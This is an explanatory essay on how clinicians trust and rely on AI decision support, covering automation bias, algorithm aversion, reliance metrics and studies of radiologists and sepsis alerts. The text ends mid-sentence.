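# Clinician trust in AI, between blind reliance and fear-driven rejection

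## Clinical AI advice, trust and reliance

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a diagnosis, a risk score, an alert or a suggested treatment. Much of the newer software uses artificial intelligence (AI), meaning models that learned from past images, records or text, whereas older programs followed rules written by people. The advice is often right but sometimes wrong, and the clinician usually can't tell which from the advice alone. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is called underreliance. Making clinicians warier of all advice reduces overreliance but increases underreliance, so the challenge is to get them to follow more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice.

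### Three kinds of advice

In mammography, an image reader marks tissue on the X-ray that it scores as suspicious, and the radiologist decides whether to call the woman back. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) cites a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI support raised sensitivity (the share of cancers found) from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no loss of specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). Some image readers do more than mark tissue. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and issues a referral decision without a physician's review.

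A risk alert combines vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient record into a score, and fires when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted one such alert, the Epic Sepsis Model, to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it independently in 2021 and found that it missed 67% of septic patients, as Hanhart and Zohar report. Its AUROC was 0.63, which means it had a 63% chance of scoring a randomly chosen septic patient above a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. Random scoring would give 50%, and a perfect model 100%.

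The third kind of advice comes from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text. For example, a doctor types in that a 54-year-old has had a fever for two weeks and has a new heart murmur, and asks what could explain it. The LLM returns a list of diagnoses with reasons, in fluent prose. The doctor chooses whether to ask and which findings to mention, and can ask a follow-up question. An image reader or an alert system allows none of this. It comments on every image or record, whether or not the doctor wants advice, whereas a doctor consults a colleague mostly when in doubt.

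The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and early February. It puts AI use at 81%, but that includes the 9% of respondents who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. The share who named at least one use was 72%, up from 48% in 2024. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Use for assistive diagnosis rose from 12% to 17%.

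These categories fit the three kinds of advice poorly. "Assistive diagnosis" could mean an image reader or an LLM, and the association gives no separate share for either. For risk prediction, it doesn't separate current from expected use. Of the physicians who thought such a tool relevant to their practice, 41% already used one or expected to by the end of 2026. Because the survey covers all specialties, including ones such as psychiatry that don't read mammograms, the 17% figure is probably a poor guide to use among radiologists. The answers are also self-reported, and a physician may well look at a risk score every day without knowing that a model produced it.

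### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

These percentages don't show what physicians do with the advice. The terms for describing that come from research on autopilots, ships and factories, especially the review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose if the agent fails. Reliance is a behaviour, which for a clinician means letting the advice change or settle a decision. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely how well it does a given task for a given group of patients.

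Lee and See describe trust as an attitude. Beliefs about a system, such as the belief that it caught the last three bleeds, shape that attitude, which in turn shapes the intention to use the system. The intention leads to action if circumstances allow, but workload, time, effort and self-confidence can all keep trust from leading to use. Lee and See give the example of an operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on.

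A doctor can also rely completely on an alert she doesn't trust. For example, a doctor on a night shift may think the sepsis alert is close to useless because she has watched it misfire all month. It fires for a patient she hasn't met while six others are waiting. Reading the chart properly would take fifteen minutes, and ordering antibiotics and blood cultures takes one, so she places the order. Her questionnaire answers would be those of a sceptic, even though her logged orders would match what the alert recommends.

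*Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies, of which 16 were qualitative, a design that mostly captures what people say about a tool. The American Medical Association's figures also measure attitudes. They show that 76% of respondents see AI as an advantage in caring for patients, but not how many of them would override a wrong AI diagnosis.

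Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the terms for faulty reliance on automation. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that could have helped. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard to how that affects the people who work with the machine. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

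Disuse of automated tools has been traced largely to false alarms, which can outnumber true ones when a condition is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients on a ward have sepsis, and that an alert catches 80% of them and fires wrongly for 10% of the rest. That makes 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven is real, even though 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity look respectable. If designers set the threshold without considering how rare the condition is, staff will soon learn to ignore the alert.

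Browne, Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in Clinical AI*, connect misuse with automation bias and disuse with algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when it is at least as accurate as the alternative. These tendencies differ from overreliance and underreliance, which are what happened in a given case and can also have other causes. The doctor on the night shift, for example, had no bias towards the alert but was fourteen minutes short of the time she needed.

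### What a clinician does when the advice is right, and when it is wrong

Trust is *calibrated* when it rises and falls with the system's reliability on the task and case at hand. Informed trust is calibrated trust based on evidence that the clinician or hospital has examined and keeps checking. Lee and See group the evidence that can support trust into performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for, and whether the current use fits that purpose). For an AI that reads retinal photographs, this evidence would be its error rate in the clinic's own patients, the kinds of photograph it handles badly, and whether its designers intended it for people who already have eye disease.

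Blind reliance is following advice without regard to whether it is likely to be right. Fear-driven rejection is refusing advice because of a perceived threat or the prospect of blame, without regard to evidence of its reliability. Behaviour separates the three, provided one looks at both kinds of case:

| | When the advice is right | When the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informed trust | Usually accepts it, and can give evidence that the tool works for such patients | Often catches it, because a check or a known weakness of the tool prompts a second look |
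| Blind reliance | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Fear-driven rejection | Rejects it | Rejects it |

Clinicians in the second row look excellent when the system is right, while those in the third do so when it is wrong. An audit that reviews only the AI's mistakes will therefore make clinicians who always reject its advice look better than they are. A careful clinician whose trust is informed by good evidence will still accept some wrong advice, but less than a clinician in the second row.

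The third row is harder to interpret because fear can't be inferred from counts of accepted and rejected advice. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) mostly kept their own diagnoses, even when the AI was right and they were wrong. They may have been afraid of blame, attached to their own judgement, or doubtful of an unfamiliar tool, and the only way to find out is to ask them. A clinician who gives little weight to a sepsis score after reading an evaluation that found it performed poorly is showing informed distrust, which is as well calibrated as informed trust.

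Unthinking acceptance and unthinking rejection of AI can also occur in the same hospital. Hanhart and Zohar draw on an ethnography by Lebovitz and colleagues, who watched radiologists work with AI tools in three departments of a teaching hospital. In one department, the radiologists questioned outputs that differed from their own reading and tried to work out which was right. In the other two, they accepted or dismissed outputs without examining them. Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the radiologists had to check the output against. A chest CT scan has neighbouring slices and earlier scans to compare, whereas a single hand X-ray offers almost nothing. If that's right, uncritical acceptance or rejection sometimes reflects a lack of evidence to check rather than the clinician's character.

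Clinicians who avoid both blind reliance and fear-driven rejection tend to make their reliance on AI conditional. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, participants first found their way around the display, then worked out how the model operated, then weighed its risks and uncertainty before deciding whether to rely on it, with what safeguards and in which settings.

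### Why moderate trust in everything is not calibrated trust

Calibrated trust depends on how capable each tool is, so it is not a midpoint between gullibility and fear. Lee and See use *resolution* to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between more and less capable systems. A clinician who trusts every tool somewhat has poor resolution if the tools differ greatly in quality.

In a hypothetical example, an AI image reader is right in 90 cases out of 100 and an AI risk alert is right in 30 out of 100, so together they are right 60% of the time. A clinician with moderate trust in both follows 60% of the advice from each, chosen at random, so her average trust exactly matches their average accuracy. She rejects 36 correct results from the reader and accepts 6 wrong ones. She also accepts 42 wrong warnings from the alert and rejects 12 correct ones. In total she makes 96 errors in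 200 cases, while a colleague who always follows the reader and never follows the alert makes 40.

The colleague's rule is still poor, because 30 of those 40 errors come from ignoring true warnings, and missing a case of sepsis does far more harm than an unnecessary blood test. The sensible response to an alert that is right three times in ten is to go and see the patient, which is a third level of reliance that suits this tool.

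The same reasoning applies within a single tool. Lee and See call trust *functionally specific* when it differs between the parts or modes of a system, and *temporally specific* when it follows changes in capability over time or between situations. A sepsis model that misses two thirds of septic patients deserves some attention when it gives an alert, but the absence of an alert is no reason for confidence that a patient doesn't have sepsis. IDx-DR's result deserves less weight when the photograph's quality is near the bottom of the range its makers tested. A single rating of a clinician's trust in the AI can't capture these differences.

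### Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trust in medical AI at all. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) distinguishes trust from reliance. A burglar who has noticed that a homeowner leaves every Monday at nine relies on her to leave again next week, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her to, in the way that a patient in chronic pain trusts the doctor who has treated him for 15 years. On several well-known accounts, trusting someone means counting on their goodwill or on their taking one's interests to heart, and AI has no motives. Other accounts hold that trust places an obligation on the one trusted, but when an AI misdiagnoses a patient, people blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital rather than the software. Hatherley concludes that AI can be reliable but never trustworthy. He worries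 mainly about patients, who would have no one to trust if their doctor simply deferred to a machine.

Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021) make a similar recommendation on political grounds in *Before and beyond trust*. They focus on the public, whom governments and companies keep urging to trust medical AI. They argue that trust leaves people dependent on the goodwill of companies that have not yet earned that trust. Reliance needs only predictable behaviour, which enforceable rules with penalties can secure. Trust may follow later if these arrangements deserve it.

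*Intentional machines* (Starke, van den Brule and colleagues, 2021) defends trust in medical AI against the charges that the idea is confused and that such trust is dangerous when the stakes are as high as they are in medicine. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that Hatherley's conclusion depends on which account of trust one picks, since at least one account allows that a machine can be trustworthy. The international panel behind *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025) settled on a minimal definition, in which trusting an AI means giving it discretion over a specific health care task. The panel added that only well-grounded trust should be promoted.

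Part of this disagreement is about words. Lee and See's definition of trust doesn't require goodwill from the machine, and Hatherley could accept everything they claim if they called it something other than trust. But the choice of words matters in practice, as Hanhart and Zohar show. They define trust in an algorithm as relying on it while checking it less. By that definition, a course that teaches doctors "calibrated trust" teaches them when to stop checking, the opposite of what its organisers want.

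In their example, a trainee reads the retinal photograph of a 58-year-old with diabetes, and IDx-DR has returned a negative result. The regulator has cleared the device, the hospital has bought it, and the main trial reported 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. These are reasons to trust the people and institutions behind the device, who made commitments and can answer for breaking them. This evidence isn't enough to decide whether to accept this result, on a photograph of borderline quality, in a clinic where the disease is less common than in the trial.

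Hanhart and Zohar concede that those who recommend calibrated trust may mean what they call calibrated reliance. The definition of informed trust above avoids most of the difficulty because it includes continued checking. Their division of labour is still useful. A clinician who doubts a result can ask the hospital who validated the tool and who monitors it now, and then has to decide separately whether the result holds for this patient.

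## How appropriate reliance is measured

Measuring whether AI advice improved or worsened a decision requires knowing what the clinician would have decided without it. If a radiologist correctly reports a wrist fracture that the AI also flagged, her report doesn't show whether she followed the AI or saw the fracture herself.

Researchers measure appropriate reliance by asking the clinician for her judgement twice. She reads the image and commits to an answer, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. The design comes from psychological research on human advice, where it is known as a judge-advisor system. The judge makes the decision, and the advisor only supplies an opinion. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) adapted the design to AI and defined two ratios that many later experiments report. The two-step procedure has since become standard.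 *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used it.

### Four outcomes and two ratios

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bone is broken. If the radiologist and the AI disagree at first, one of them must be right, and she then either switches to the AI's answer or keeps her own. That gives four possible outcomes:

| First judgement | AI advice | Final judgement | Outcome |
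|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Over many cases, the counts of these outcomes yield the two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)
- Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + overreliance)

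Relative AI reliance is the share of a clinician's initial mistakes that she corrects when the AI offers the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of her initial right answers that she keeps when the AI offers a wrong one. A clinician who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and one who never follows it scores 0 and 1. Schemmer and colleagues treat a score of 1 on both as a theoretical ideal, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot. The study of dermatologists who mostly kept their own diagnoses used both measures.

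A high score on one ratio can come from habit alone. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, about 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Among those who got the advice without an explanation, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance was 30%, so they kept their first answer in 72% of the cases where the AI was wrong and in 70% of those where it was right. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but the pattern looks more like reluctance to switch, with hardly any ability to tell good advice from bad. People do barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so it would be surprising if they could judge the AI's verdicts on them.

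If a clinician switches to the AI's answer at random, the two ratios add up to about 1, however often she switches. Only a sum clearly above 1 is evidence that she can tell when the AI is right.

### Why cases of initial agreement reveal nothing about reliance

Suppose a clinician and an AI each judge the same 200 cases, again with a yes-or-no answer. Before she sees any advice, their answers compare as follows:

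| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right at first | 115 | 25 |
| Clinician wrong at first | 45 | 15 |

The clinician's first answer matches the AI's in 130 cases, and that shared answer is right in 115 of them and wrong in 15. If she keeps it, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) therefore doesn't count such cases as reliance outcomes. Occasionally a clinician abandons an answer that the AI has confirmed, but then she is following neither the AI nor her first judgement. The two ratios use only the 70 cases of disagreement.

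Including the other 130 cases makes a large difference. Suppose the clinician accepts 27 of the 45 corrections and resists 20 of the 25 misleading answers. Her relative AI reliance is then 0.6 and her relative self-reliance is 0.8. A study that recorded only her final answers would show that she accepted right advice in 142 of 160 cases (89%) and wrong advice in 20 of 40 (50%). The 50% overstates how often the AI misled her, because she had already made 15 of those 20 errors before it gave any advice. It misled her in 5 of the 25 cases where her first answer was right and its advice was wrong.

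Raees and Papangelis call scoring by final answers the traditional view of reliance. Ten of their 22 experiments used it, ten used the ratios, and two judged whether the technology's influence on the decision helped or harmed. Because these methods differ, one paper might report 50% overreliance and another 20% for the same behaviour.

The ratios include only cases where the clinician and the AI disagreed, so they leave out false reassurance, which can hurt patients. In the 15 cases that both got wrong, the clinician might have had doubts and ordered another scan if the AI hadn't agreed with her.

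Reliance is also harder to measure when a diagnosis has more than two possible answers. In an experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 lay participants chose between a cold, influenza and dengue fever. A participant could choose influenza when the AI's answer was a cold and the patient had dengue. If the participant then switched to the AI's answer, that would be reliance, but neither ratio would count it because both answers were wrong.

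### When selective use beats always following

If the cases that both get right stay right, and those that both get wrong stay wrong, the clinician's final accuracy depends only on the two ratios:

Final accuracy = (115 + 45 × relative AI reliance + 25 × relative self-reliance) ÷ 200

| Use of the advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
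| Always follows | 1 | 0 | 160 | 80% |
| Never follows | 0 | 1 | 140 | 70% |
| Selective | 0.6 | 0.8 | 162 | 81% |
| Selective, less open to correction | 0.5 | 0.8 | 157.5 | 78.75% |

Perfect selection would give 185 right answers, or 92.5%. A clinician who catches four out of five of the AI's misleading answers and accepts 60% of its corrections scores one percentage point higher than one who follows the AI blindly. If she accepts only half the corrections, she scores lower than the blind follower.

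Always following gives 115 + 45 right answers. Selective use is better when

115 + 45 × relative AI reliance + 25 × relative self-reliance > 115 + 45

which simplifies to

25 × relative self-reliance > 45 × (1 − relative AI reliance)

The left side is the number of AI errors she catches, and the right side is the number of valid corrections she turns down. With rates of 0.6 and 0.8, she catches 20 errors and turns down 18 corrections. If the first rate falls to 0.5, she still catches 20 errors but turns down 22.5 corrections on average. Schemmer and colleagues state the same condition in general form, replacing 25 and 45 with the number of disagreements of each kind.

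Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her answer when the AI is wrong, and 1 minus relative AI reliance is how often she keeps it when the AI is right. Dividing both sides shows that the first rate has to be more than 1.8 times the second (45 ÷ 25). If she can't tell when the AI is wrong, the two rates are equal, and overriding it lowers her accuracy on average. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove a matching result for settings where the person sees the advice from the start. They show that someone who can't tell right advice from wrong never has a higher expected accuracy than the AI.

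The better the AI, the harder it is for a clinician using it to outperform the AI alone. If only the AI were right in 60 cases and only the clinician in 10, she would have to keep her own answer more than six times as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Few people could do that with a tool whose rare errors look like its correct answers.

When the condition fails, whether clinicians should defer to the AI or check it still depends on time, responsibility and the kind of case. Even the clinician at 78.75% does almost nine points better than she would alone. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious. If the 20 AI errors she catches are false alarms and the 18 corrections she rejects are for bleeds she missed, her patients would be better off if she always followed the AI, even though she scores 81%.

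### Trust ratings, acceptance rates and override rates

Collecting two judgements per case takes time, so many studies ask clinicians to rate their trust instead. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, a 2026 study in nephrology and obstetrics, 16 clinicians gave a tool called AICare an average trust rating of 5.18 out of 7. That figure doesn't show whether the tool deserved that much trust or which advice the clinicians followed. The nine senior clinicians gave slightly higher ratings than the seven juniors (5.37 against 4.94), yet the tool's logs show that they also checked more. The groups are too small for the difference in ratings to mean much, but someone who saw only the ratings might well have guessed that the seniors checked less.

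Ratings predict behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance explained about 18% of the variation in how far they agreed with the AI's advice. But even a perfect prediction of agreement wouldn't help much in measuring appropriate reliance, because agreement includes accepting both right and wrong advice. In the hotel review experiment, participants with more trust had slightly higher relative AI reliance and slightly lower relative self-reliance. They accepted more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, so their reliance was no better calibrated.

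Acceptance and override rates describe behaviour, and software can log them automatically, but Schoeffer and colleagues show with a small example why they aren't enough. An AI makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person accepts seven of the ten. If she accepts the seven right ones, all ten of her decisions are correct. If she instead overrides three right ones, she accepts all three wrong ones, and only four of her decisions are correct. Her acceptance rate is 70% either way, but her accuracy can range from 40% to 100%.

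In the 200 cases, two clinicians could also have the same override rate but different accuracy. The clinician with ratios of 0.6 and 0.8 ends up agreeing with the AI in 162 cases, which is an override rate of 19%, and has an accuracy of 81%. A colleague who accepted all 25 misleading answers and only 7 of the 45 corrections would agree with the AI just as often, but his accuracy would be 61%.

An override rate can still show that something is wrong if the AI's accuracy is known. If an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, a clinician who overrides more than 40% of its recommendations must end up less accurate than the AI, because more than half of her overrides replace correct answers with wrong ones. But no override rate can show that reliance is appropriate. The 40% limit also doesn't apply to a sepsis alert for which only one alarm in seven is real. Staff who dismiss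 six out of seven of these alarms may be dismissing only the false ones, or they may be acting on a false alarm and dismissing the real one.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, a 2026 study of physicians, measures reliance against the accuracy of the AI's output. It reports 23.9% overreliance and 4.6% aversion for one system. However, both figures come from rankings. An output that a physician ranked first for reliance counted as trusted, and one ranked second or third counted as not trusted. A correct output ranked second to another correct output would count as aversion, even if the physician would have acted on it. The rankings are some evidence about reliance, but they don't measure whether physicians would change a diagnosis in response to the AI.

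A single score that merges both kinds of error can also mislead. If most advice is right, the score can rise simply because people accept more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the study found no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. Separate ratios can show a gain on one kind of error and a loss on the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

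### Misuse and disuse in six diagnostic studies

Most experiments in this field recruit lay people, as did 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) instead pools six studies with more than 300 medical professionals. Twelve radiologists read knee MRI scans, seven orthopaedic specialists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, and 21 professionals classified heart tracings. The other 274 took part in three endoscopy studies, assessing possible bleeding, inflammation of the small bowel and the severity of ulcerative colitis. All participants recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's second opinion and then gave a final diagnosis. The AI was right about 80% of the time in the studies for which the paper reports its accuracy.

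When the AI contradicted them, participants changed their diagnosis in 28% of cases, ranging from 13% for knee scans to 44% for spinal X-rays. Cabitza and colleagues call overreliance misuse and underreliance disuse. Misuse was uncommon. When the AI was wrong, participants' odds of abandoning a correct diagnosis were only about a fifth of their odds of keeping it. When the AI was right, their odds of keeping a wrong diagnosis were about twice their odds of correcting it. The paper gives two slightly different pooled estimates for each figure, but both support the same conclusion.

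That converts roughly to a relative AI reliance of 0.35 and a relative self-reliance of 0.8. A clinician with those ratios would get about 75% of the 200 example cases right, more than she would alone but well short of the AI's 80%. The actual gain in accuracy was also modest, at 3.5 percentage points in the paper's pooled results (the abstract gives 2). It ranged from 1 point for knee scans to 9 for spinal X-rays.

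The X-ray study differs from the others because its specialists accepted correct advice more often than they refused it. They improved the most, although the AI was less accurate than they were on average. The colitis study also showed a gain from a weaker AI. A weaker AI can help if it is right in some cases that the clinician gets wrong and the clinician can recognise those cases. But the X-ray study had only seven readers and twelve images, so its 9-point improvement could easily be smaller in a larger trial.

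Cabitza and colleagues conclude that disuse is more common and more consequential than overreliance, which is the usual worry. The evidence for this is fairly strong when the AI gives a second opinion after the clinician has decided, but much weaker when an AI image reader shows its marks from the start. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who must first commit to an answer may anchor on it, which may reduce overreliance. Measuring both disuse and overreliance requires that initial answer, so the measurement procedure can change how common each is relative to the other.

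The headline score from Cabitza and colleagues should be read with more caution. They put appropriate reliance at 28%, which they class as poor, and call anything from 60% excellent. But they divide by all cases, including those where the clinician and AI agreed from the start. In the example of 200 cases, a clinician who handled every disagreement perfectly would get credit for 70 cases, or 35%, which they would class as fair. She could score higher only if her confidence rose when she and the AI were both right or fell when both were wrong. A radiologist who is already fully confident in a correct diagnosis gets no credit when the AI agrees, because her confidence can't rise. The 28% therefore doesn't mean that clinicians handled 72% of the advice badly. Tracking confidence is still a good idea because it could detect false reassurance, which the two ratios miss.

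### The case against measuring reliance

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers focus too much on measuring trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. Clinicians often use only part of a recommendation, such as some aspects of a suggested treatment, so recording their response as either acceptance or rejection misdescribes it. The AI's role in an experiment may also be unrealistic. Advice that clinicians take seriously in a study serves no purpose on a ward if it appears after they have placed the order.

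They also object that the AI usually performs only part of the clinician's task. A wrong diagnosis from the AI may count as misleading in an experiment, but on a ward it might prompt a further test or an early follow-up that helps the patient. A tool may also be useful in ways nobody set out to measure, such as helping clinicians justify a decision to colleagues or explain it to a patient.

The criticism that these experiments are artificial is hard to dismiss. The 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied mostly on lay people, and seven used a simulated AI. Even the professionals in the six diagnostic studies judged images for a questionnaire, not for patients awaiting treatment. The resulting ratios are probably a better guide to how the two errors compare than to how often either would occur on a ward.

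Partial reliance is a particular problem with LLMs. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that LLM output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. If an LLM lists five possible diagnoses with the right one in third place, and the doctor adds two of them to her own list, it is unclear whether she accepted the advice. The two-step design can still work, but the results no longer divide neatly into four outcomes. Experts could grade her plans from before and after she sees the output, without knowing which is which, and then check whether good suggestions improved her plan and bad ones made it worse.

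The argument about helpful side effects is weaker, because side effects can also be harmful. A wrong AI diagnosis may lead to a useful blood test, but also to a needless biopsy. Researchers can record the tests and treatments that follow the advice and count both kinds. A tool that helps doctors explain a decision to patients may be worth having for that reason, but this benefit doesn't show how often doctors adopt the tool's errors. Sivaraman and colleagues accept part of this. They want to keep measures of trust and reliance, and they ask for experiments that place the AI within the clinician's wider work. Their objections count much more against treating good ratios as proof of clinical benefit than against using them to find out which error is more common.

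Both ratios are hard to calculate in routine care because they require a first judgement and a known right answer, and a ward often has neither. An alert may fire before the doctor has seen the patient, and treatment may begin before anyone knows whether the patient had sepsis. When the first judgement is missing, Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating it with a statistical model built from cases that people solved without AI. The model approximates how clinicians tend to judge such cases, but not what a particular doctor would have done with a particular patient.

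## Why clinicians accept wrong advice

A common safeguard for clinical AI is to have a clinician review its output and catch its mistakes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. They can make two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice, such as by recalling a healthy woman because the AI marked harmless tissue on her mammogram. In an error of omission, the clinician misses something the AI didn't flag, such as a cancer in an unmarked part of the image.

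Errors of omission are harder to notice because there is no advice on the screen to question. They are also harder to measure, because a radiologist who never looks closely at an unmarked corner of the image doesn't change her mind. Researchers can detect the error only by comparing her reading with radiologists' readings of the same image without AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes an eye-tracking experiment on breast screening in the UK's National Health Service. Ten readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI, a large drop given that the AI had only failed to mark something. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the 39%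 figure doesn't predict sensitivity in routine screening.

### Two early experiments with images

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

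Radiologists were right about 40 percentage points more often when the advice was right, and the other physicians about 38 points more often. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they were still less accurate when it was wrong. Both groups were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, so some physicians probably had doubts and followed the advice anyway.

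Gaube and colleagues call physicians susceptible if they gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. By this definition, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians were susceptible, while 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others got both cases right. Two cases per person are too few to show that some physicians are gullible and others critical. If every radiologist had an even chance of getting each case right, 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right, which is close to what happened. None of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured predicted who was susceptible.

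Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI suggested a category each time. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the suggestion was right:

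| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were wrong, an inexperienced radiologist graded between two and three of the 12 mammograms correctly, and a very experienced one between five and six. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that the effect on highly experienced radiologists was a surprise.

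Neither experiment measured accuracy without advice, so neither shows how much harm the wrong advice did. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right on their own, then right suggestions raised their score by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40, which together make up the 60-point gap. If their unaided score would have been lower, more of the gap came from the benefit of right suggestions.

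### Proposed causes of automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too much on the first answer one sees. A radiologist who reads "pneumonia" before looking at the X-ray may look for shadows that fit pneumonia and pay less attention to the thin line that marks a collapsed lung. Gaube and colleagues suggest that anchoring occurred in their experiment, and they cite earlier research that found it in radiologists. But they didn't test for it, since all their participants saw the advice along with the X-ray and nobody formed a first impression without it. A proper test would give the same wrong advice to some clinicians before they look at the X-ray and to others afterwards.

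A clinician may also stop looking once she has an answer, and so miss the evidence against the advice even if she judges everything she sees correctly. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice was especially damaging on two X-rays that required physicians to look behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss disease. On another, physicians could have found the answer by adjusting the contrast and magnifying the image.

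The eye-tracking experiment comes closest to testing this explanation in clinicians. The readers' gaze changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong, which fits the idea that prompts redirect the search. This doesn't prove that readers searched less, or that the change in gaze caused them to miss the cancers, because a reader can look straight at a tumour and still decide that it's normal tissue.

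Workload plausibly makes this worse, as in the example of the doctor on the night shift. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and a thorough check takes ten minutes. A doctor who checks every case will spend 200 minutes for each error she finds, even if her checks never fail. If the tool improves and is wrong in only 1% of cases, finding each error takes her 1,000 minutes. A busy doctor therefore has more reason to stop checking as the tool gets better.

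When several people or systems check the same thing, each person can also feel less responsible because they count on the others. A radiologist might look less carefully at a scan that an AI has already checked. The trial registration *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, lists this diffused responsibility among the causes of automation bias, along with time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives to work fast. The trial did not vary any of these factors.

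Researchers could test the effect of time pressure fairly easily by giving some clinicians less time per case than others. Diffused responsibility is harder to test because nobody in an experiment with written cases is responsible for a patient. Physicians still accept wrong advice in these experiments, which suggests that diffused responsibility isn't a necessary cause, although it could well add to the problem on a ward.

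Some acceptance of wrong advice requires no bias at all. Imagine a doctor who is 70% confident that a bone is broken, and an AI, right 90% of the time, that reports no fracture. If the AI's errors are unrelated to hers, the probability of a fracture falls to about 21%:

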